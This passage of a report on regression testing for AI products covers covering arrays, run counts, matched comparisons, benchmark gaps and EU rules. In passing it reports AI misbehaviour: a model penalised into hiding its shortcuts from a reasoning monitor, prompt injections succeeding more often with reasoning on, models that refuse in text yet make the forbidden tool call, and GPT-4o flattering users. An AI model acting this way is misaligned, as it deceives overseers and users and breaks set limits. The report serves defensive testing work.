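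A rule such as "don't reveal anything sensitive" has no comparable test. Whether an appointment is sensitive depends on its title, the recipient and what the recipient already knows. If developers ask a second model to decide, adding a feature may change its judgement too, as adding retrieved documents changed guard models' verdicts. Testers can estimate how often such a model is wrong, but they can't prove it will be right about a particular email.

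Rules about actions require less of this judgement because they are cruder. A ban on all outside email is easy to verify but blocks harmless messages. A ban on outside email that contains private data is more useful, but only as reliable as the labels that mark data as private. Developers can reduce the uncertainty by setting fixed rules for the actions that would do the most damage and having the system ask the user about doubtful cases.

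Many of the interactions measured in AI systems involve no forbidden action. When reasoning makes a model more willing to answer a harmful question, the harm is in the text. Rules that check email addresses or payment limits can't detect it, so developers still have to test what the model writes.

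## Which regression tests would catch these interactions before release?

Matched comparisons would have caught most of the interactions in this report, provided that testers ran them in realistic sessions and checked what the system did as well as what it said. The number of runs is a bigger obstacle than the number of configurations, because a handful of configurations can cover every pair of settings. If a safeguard's failure rate doubles from, for example, 1% to 2%, testers need thousands of runs to notice the change.

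### Covering every pair of settings

A product with ten on-off settings has 1,024 configurations, but six are enough to test every pair of settings in all four on-off combinations. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way to choose them. Each setting is on in the first configuration and in two of the other five, and no two settings have the same two. There are ten ways to choose two configurations out of five, so this works for up to ten settings.

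To see why it works, take any two features. Both are on in the first configuration. Since they don't share the same two others, each is on somewhere without the other. Between them they use at most four of the other five configurations, so both are off in at least one. In general:

most on-off settings that N configurations can cover = ways to choose N/2 items (rounded up) from N − 1

Seven configurations can cover 15 settings and eight can cover 35, so a product with 20 features needs only eight.

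For reasoning, memory and tools, four of the eight possible configurations are enough. The only two sets of four that work are the configurations with an even number of features on and those with an odd number.

| Reasoning | Memory | Tools | Even set | Odd set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | yes | |
| on | off | off | | yes |
| off | on | off | | yes |
| off | off | on | | yes |
| on | on | off | yes | |
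| on | off | on | yes | |
| off | on | on | yes | |
| on | on | on | | yes |

The even set covers every pair but leaves out the configuration with all three features on, which many users run. The odd set includes it but never tests two features without the third. If testers can run only four configurations, they should choose the odd set. With three features, though, they can usually run all eight.

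Some settings can't be combined. OpenAI, for example, kept memory off for ChatGPT agent in 2025. Serra and colleagues explain that finding the smallest set of test configurations becomes much harder once some pairs of settings are forbidden, and no known method always does it quickly. This probably matters little for an AI product with a few dozen settings, because a slightly larger set adds only a few configurations.

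### How many settings does a failure involve?

Testing pairs of settings is enough only if failures rarely depend on three or more. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined failures in ordinary software and counted how many conditions had to be true at the same time to cause each one. A microwave oven that fails only at high power with the timer at 20 minutes has a count of two.

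In 109 recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs of conditions would have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six. Testing pairs worked less well on the planning software for a NASA spacecraft, where it revealed over 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of the bugs in two other parts of the system. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) give a range of 50% to 97% across studies.

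The US standards agency NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule on its page *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, and recommends testing combinations of four to six settings for strong assurance. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared 295,624 sets of tests for ordinary software and found that the share of combinations a set covered was a valid predictor of how well it detected faults.

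The medical figures may overstate the share of simple faults, because only 109 of the 342 recalls gave enough detail to count the conditions. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the approach may work less well when a failure depends on a sequence of events. Claude Code's loss of its earlier reasoning depended on such a sequence. A covering array would have missed it unless someone had listed "idle for an hour" as a setting.

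The rule also may not apply to trained models. Kuhn (2016) examined 7,685 conditions in avionics code and found that the number of variables per condition had a similar distribution to the number of settings involved in each software fault. Perhaps software failures involve few settings because programmers write conditions with few variables. A model's weights contain no such conditions, although the software around the model does.

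Direct evidence from trained models is mixed. In *M³-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) gave four models 1,500 questions about images. They altered each image in 20 ways, such as by blurring it, and each question in 20 ways, such as by adding typing errors, which made 400 combinations. Qwen2.5-VL answered 540 questions correctly under every change applied alone, but got 29% of those wrong under at least one combination. For Qwen3-VL, the figure was 26% of 658 questions. About 90% of the failures recurred when the researchers repeated the tests, so chance explains few of them.

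Wan and Wang then compared ways of choosing 25 combinations to test. For their covering arrays, they treated the kind and strength of each change as four separate settings.

| How testers chose the 25 combinations | Vulnerable questions found, across the four models |
|---|---|
| At random | 40% to 46% |
| Covering arrays for pairs | 51% to 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 61% to 68% |
| Combinations that other models had failed most often | 66% to 80% |

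Records of past failures were generally the best guide. Developers could apply this by first testing each new model on the requests and configurations that caused problems for earlier models. This evidence is indirect because Wan and Wang varied the inputs to a model, not the features of a product.

In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) found a more encouraging result in five smaller models that classify images or text. They measured accuracy under one or two changes at a time, then predicted it for three or four changes with an overall error of less than 7%. The two findings are compatible because Arif and colleagues predicted average accuracy over many inputs, whereas Wan and Wang looked for individual questions that failed at least once. So tests of pairs may be good enough to warn of a large drop in average accuracy, but an error of several percentage points is too big for a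 safeguard meant to fail only 1% of the time.

### Covering a pair is not measuring it

A covering array guarantees that each pair of settings appears in some test. To measure how two features affect a safeguard together, testers need its failure rate in four configurations that differ only in those features. Let r11 be the rate with both features on, r10 with only the first on, r01 with only the second on, and r00 with neither. Then:

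interaction contrast = (r11 − r10) − (r01 − r00)

In an invented example, an assistant carries out these shares of harmful requests:

| | Tools off | Tools on |
|---|---|---|
| Memory off | 2% (r00) | 6% (r01) |
| Memory on | 3% (r10) | 15% (r11) |

Tools raise the rate by 4 points without memory and by 12 points with it, so the contrast is 8 points. Someone who had tested each feature alone would have expected a rate of 7% with both on, less than half the actual 15%.

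The contrast helps developers decide what to repair, but the release decision depends on r11. If the four rates were 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, the contrast would be zero, but the product would still fail half the time with both features on.

Whether two features interact can also depend on whether testers compare rates by difference or by ratio. In Anthropic's computer-use results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, described earlier, reasoning raised the success rate of prompt injections by 22.8 points without extra safeguards and by 12.4 points with them, a contrast of −10.4. But reasoning roughly doubled the rate in both cases, so there was hardly any interaction by ratio. Differences are usually more useful for release decisions because they measure the extra failures that users would experience.

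The even set in the earlier table can't supply a contrast, because the third feature changes along with the other two. Suppose that failures start at 2%, that reasoning adds 3 points, memory 1 and tools 4, and that no features interact. The even set would produce these rates:

| Configuration | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Reasoning and memory | 6% |
| Reasoning and tools | 9% |
| Memory and tools | 7% |

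A tester who ignored reasoning and calculated the contrast for memory and tools would get (7 − 6) − (9 − 2) = −6 points. The true value is zero, so the error is twice the effect of reasoning. A covering array is therefore good for finding gross faults, such as a guard model that stops running in some configuration, but poor for measuring changes in a failure rate. For three features, running all eight configurations solves this problem.

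### How many runs are enough?

Because a model's answers vary, testers need enough runs to separate a real change from chance. A standard formula for comparing two failure rates, p1 and p2, is:

runs per configuration = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] ÷ (p1 − p2)²

The number 7.85 comes from two common choices, a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the stated size (the power).

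| What testers want to detect | Runs per configuration | Configurations | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rise from 10% to 20% | 200 | 2 | 400 |
| A rise from 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 2 | 4,600 |
| A contrast of 1 point (three rates of 1%, one of 2%) | 3,900 | 4 | 15,500 |

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) puts the cost of a complex agent run with a leading model at $5 to $15. At that price, detecting the rise from 1% to 2% would cost between $23,000 and $69,000. Simple tasks cost far less. The paper's own experiments cost $227 for 7,605 runs, or about 3 cents per run.

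Using the same requests in both configurations can reduce the number of runs. What matters then is how many requests change from safe to unsafe (worse) and how many change the other way (better), as shares of all requests:

requests = 7.85 × [worse + better − (worse − better)²] ÷ (worse − better)²

If the feature makes 1% of requests start failing the safety test and none stop failing, testers who run the same requests with and without it need about 780 instead of 2,300. If 1.5% start failing and 0.5% stop, they need about 1,560. Matching requests this way doesn't reduce the number needed if a request that fails in one configuration is no more likely than any other to fail in the second.

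Testers can also use a sequential test, in which they check the evidence after each run and stop once it is strong enough in either direction. The stopping thresholds account for this repeated checking, which would otherwise produce too many false alarms. Bhardwaj reports that sequential testing cut the number of runs by 78%.

Another of Bhardwaj's methods compares summaries of how an agent behaves, such as which tools it uses and how many steps it takes. It detected 86% of changes in a test where pass-or-fail results detected none. But a change in behaviour doesn't necessarily make the agent less safe, so someone would still have to look at what changed.

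Bhardwaj also recommends adding "inconclusive" to the pass and fail verdicts, which is useful when testers see no failures. A system that fails 3% of the time still has about a one in twenty chance of completing 100 runs without a failure, so 100 clean runs are inconclusive if the limit is a 1% failure rate. Testers need about 300 clean runs to rule out a 1% rate with the same confidence.

Large suites also produce false alarms. Testing ten features against six safeguards takes 60 comparisons, and about three will look significant by chance at the 5% level. Testers should repeat any comparison that looks significant with new requests before anyone tries to fix the product.

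### Building the suite

Each safeguard needs at least one property that testers can check.

| Safeguard | Property to check |
|---|---|
| Refusal | The system neither answers a harmful request nor makes a forbidden tool call |
| System prompt rule against outside email | No message goes to an outside address |
| Guard model | It flags a harmful question with or without harmless documents attached |
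| Approval step | No restricted action takes effect before someone approves it |
| Monitor | It flags runs in which other evidence shows that the model cheated |
| Instruction given during a session | The agent still follows it after compaction |

A system that only raised alarms would pass all six checks, so the suite also needs harmless requests to measure how often the safeguards interfere with them.

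Some of these properties depend mostly on ordinary code, which testers can check with little effort. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) adapts three standard techniques for this. A *trace* records every step an agent takes. *Assertions* compare the trace with the expected behaviour and can stop a release if they differ. A *mock* replaces the language model with prewritten responses, so the rest of the system behaves the same way each time.

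For example, a mock could issue a command to delete an email without approval. If the approval step is ordinary code, one run is enough to check that it blocks the command. Another mock could record what the software sends to the model after a simulated idle hour and several more turns. This would have directly tested for Claude Code's missing reasoning, except where the display change hid the fault. Developers can run such tests after every change, but measuring how often the real model would try to delete the email still requires the repeated runs described above.

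For tests with the real model, the core of the suite should compare results with and without each feature, using identical wording and the same scoring method. Testers should also run the version without the feature twice, to measure how much results vary by chance. They need to score tool calls as well as the written reply, because models sometimes refuse in the reply but make the tool call anyway.

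Tests that use short sessions and an empty memory would miss many of the problems. Testers can adapt the experiment from *Governance Decay*, in which a forbidden request follows compaction, by letting the software summarise the session several times before the request. They can also adapt the experiment from *The Memory Trap*, in which a high-stakes task follows a harmless chore. The agent should write its own notes, because notes written by testers may be narrower than the agent's.

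These tests should run on the exact build that the public gets, including its system prompt, default settings and app. Testers can check the main properties in all eight configurations of reasoning, memory and tools, and use a covering array for the remaining settings. Testing six properties with 800 requests each in all eight configurations takes 38,400 runs. That would cost about $1,150 at 3 cents a run and $192,000 at $5 a run, so developers of complex agents would probably run the full suite only for major changes.

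### Which test would have caught which interaction?

The table applies this approach to the interactions from earlier sections. In most rows, the middle column lists the test researchers used to find the interaction, so we know the test can work. The tests for GPT-4o and Claude Code are suggestions based on the companies' reviews.

| Interaction | Test that would catch it | Test that would miss it |
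|---|---|---|
| Reasoning made Qwen3 answer more harmful requests | Same requests with reasoning on and off | Requests in one mode only |
| Reasoning made Sonnet 4.5 easier to attack in computer use | Reasoning on and off in each kind of work | The same comparison in coding only |
| A penalty taught a Google model not to mention its shortcuts | Counting shortcuts in the finished solutions | Searching the reasoning for suspicious terms |
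| Newer models can solve harder problems without written reasoning | Hard problems with no written working allowed | Replaying older models' reasoning to the monitor |
| Tools weakened refusals | Checking the tool calls | Reading only the written reply |
| Image tools weakened refusals | Judging the final answer with tools on and off | Checking only the tool calls |
| Retrieved documents made guard models miss harm | Harmful questions with and without documents | Measuring false alarms only |
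| Guard models raised more false alarms on unfinished answers | Harmless answers, checked as the model writes them | Complete answers only |
| Notes from minor chores led agents to skip important checks | The agent's own notes, then a high-stakes task | Scanning memory for malicious text |
| Violations increased as memory grew | The same requests with memory saved at several points | One session with an empty memory |
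| Summaries dropped users' rules | Rule, compaction, then a forbidden request | Scores for completing the task |
| Combined training changes may have made GPT-4o flatter users | A flattery test on versions with and without each change | Users' thumbs-up ratings |
| Claude Code discarded its earlier reasoning | Several turns after an idle hour, in more than one interface | Short, uninterrupted sessions |
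| A length limit, together with other prompt changes, made Claude Code worse | Broad evaluations with the limit and the other changes removed separately and together | A narrow set of coding tests |
| Claude's app had election safeguards that its API lacked | Recording everything the app displays | Comparing only the text of the answers |

Many of the tests in the last column are reasonable tests of something other than safety, and are misleading only when developers treat them as evidence about safety.

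Matched comparisons can reveal an interaction even if nobody knows its cause, as with reasoning and refusals. But testers still have to suspect that a property might change to test for it. GPT-4o would have passed any suite that didn't test for flattery, however many configurations the suite covered.

### How much do existing benchmarks leave out?

Developers often build their test suites from public benchmarks. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much unsafe behaviour three such benchmarks leave uncovered. Its method, SafeAudit, turns each benchmark into a short list of safety rules. A language model reads each unsafe case and writes a rule that would have prevented it. The researchers then remove redundant rules, keeping enough to make all the benchmark's unsafe cases safe.

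Next, another model lists sequences of tool calls that could go wrong and writes realistic scenarios around them in which the user isn't trying to cause harm. In one, a user asks an agent to reply to an invoice and use the payment link from the same email. The agent replies to the right email but copies the link from a different, forwarded message that may be malicious.

The researchers add the benchmark's rules to the agent's system prompt one at a time and remove each scenario once the agent handles it safely. The *uncovered rate* is the share of all generated scenarios that remain unsafe after the last rule is added. Across 12 simulated environments with 500 scenarios each, it averaged 45% for GPT-4o-mini, 30% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 19% for Llama-3.1-8B. The rates ranged from 5.6% for Claude in a web search environment to 78.0% for GPT-4o-mini in one with utility tools.

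Stronger models had lower uncovered rates in the five environments where Chen and colleagues tested them, but none reached zero. GPT-5's rate was between 6.6% and 13.4%, compared with 27.8% to 46.4% for Qwen3-32B. All these models were old by late 2026, so newer models may have lower rates.

The rules were only text in the system prompt, so a scenario could be uncovered even when the benchmark had a relevant rule, because the agent ignored it. The model that judged safety was right 91.5% of the time in an earlier test, so its mistakes could account for some of GPT-5's remaining cases. But a scenario counted as uncovered only if the agent was judged unsafe after every added rule, so one run judged safe by chance was enough to exclude it. The exact rates are uncertain, but a second judge model also found many uncovered cases.

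The uncovered rate rose as the researchers tested more scenarios, then levelled off. Developers could use a similar plateau to decide when to stop writing scenarios for their own suites, but it only means that one method of generating scenarios has stopped finding new problems. SafeAudit varied tools and users' requests, so it might not reveal what happens after compaction or with months of memory.

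### When should developers repeat the tests?

A change to any part that a safeguard depends on is a reason to repeat the safeguard's tests. Such changes include a new model, a cheaper summariser, an edited system prompt, a new tool or a higher reasoning effort. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies' safety policies already set out when and how often to evaluate models, for example during training and before and after deployment.

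The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary code that helps providers of general-purpose AI models comply with the EU's AI Act. It says that risk assessment should include, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, the system's architecture, other software that may use the model, and the computing resources available when the model runs. A model with new tools or a larger reasoning budget can therefore present a different risk even if its weights haven't changed.

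The law firm Kennedys explains that, under the code, providers should also run lighter evaluations at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. Providers must reassess their safety framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, they must also submit a safety report before release and update it as risks evolve.

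These provisions give providers good reason to re-evaluate a system when they add tools or increase its reasoning budget. A lighter evaluation might still miss an interaction if it repeated only a few standard tests without the new feature. A matched comparison would be a better use of the same effort.

The safety chapter also leaves out many of the products where these interactions occur. It applies to providers of models with systemic risk, not to AI systems. Its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be covered, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. A smaller company that adds memory to another company's model would generally fall outside the chapter. Systemic risk means large-scale harm, so a lost instruction about one person's inbox would be unlikely to count.

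### Releasing in stages

Some failures are too rare for any test suite of practical size to catch reliably. If a fault appears in one of every 10,000 sessions, a suite of 5,000 sessions has about a 61% chance of missing it. A release to a small group of users who run 100,000 sessions would produce about ten cases. The Future of Life Institute's overview lists phased access among the code's safety measures, along with filters and continuous monitoring.

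A staged release works best as another matched comparison. The company randomly assigns users to the old or new version and measures the same properties as in its regression tests, such as the number of restricted actions taken without approval. These measurements matter more than users' ratings, which didn't reveal GPT-4o's flattery.

Few ordinary users make seriously harmful requests, so a staged release may reveal little about refusals. It may also end before memories have accumulated for months. The first users bear the risk of any failure, so a staged release is a poor way to test irreversible actions. Developers should keep strict limits on those actions during the early stages, even if the test suite found no problem.

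Developers can turn incidents after release into new regression tests. The EU code requires providers to report some incidents, with deadlines of 2 days for a serious disruption to critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious harm to a person's health, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). To turn an incident into a test, developers need the whole configuration, including the model version, system prompt, tools, memories and any session summary. If they keep only the last request and answer, they may be unable to reproduce a failure that began with an instruction lost hours earlier.
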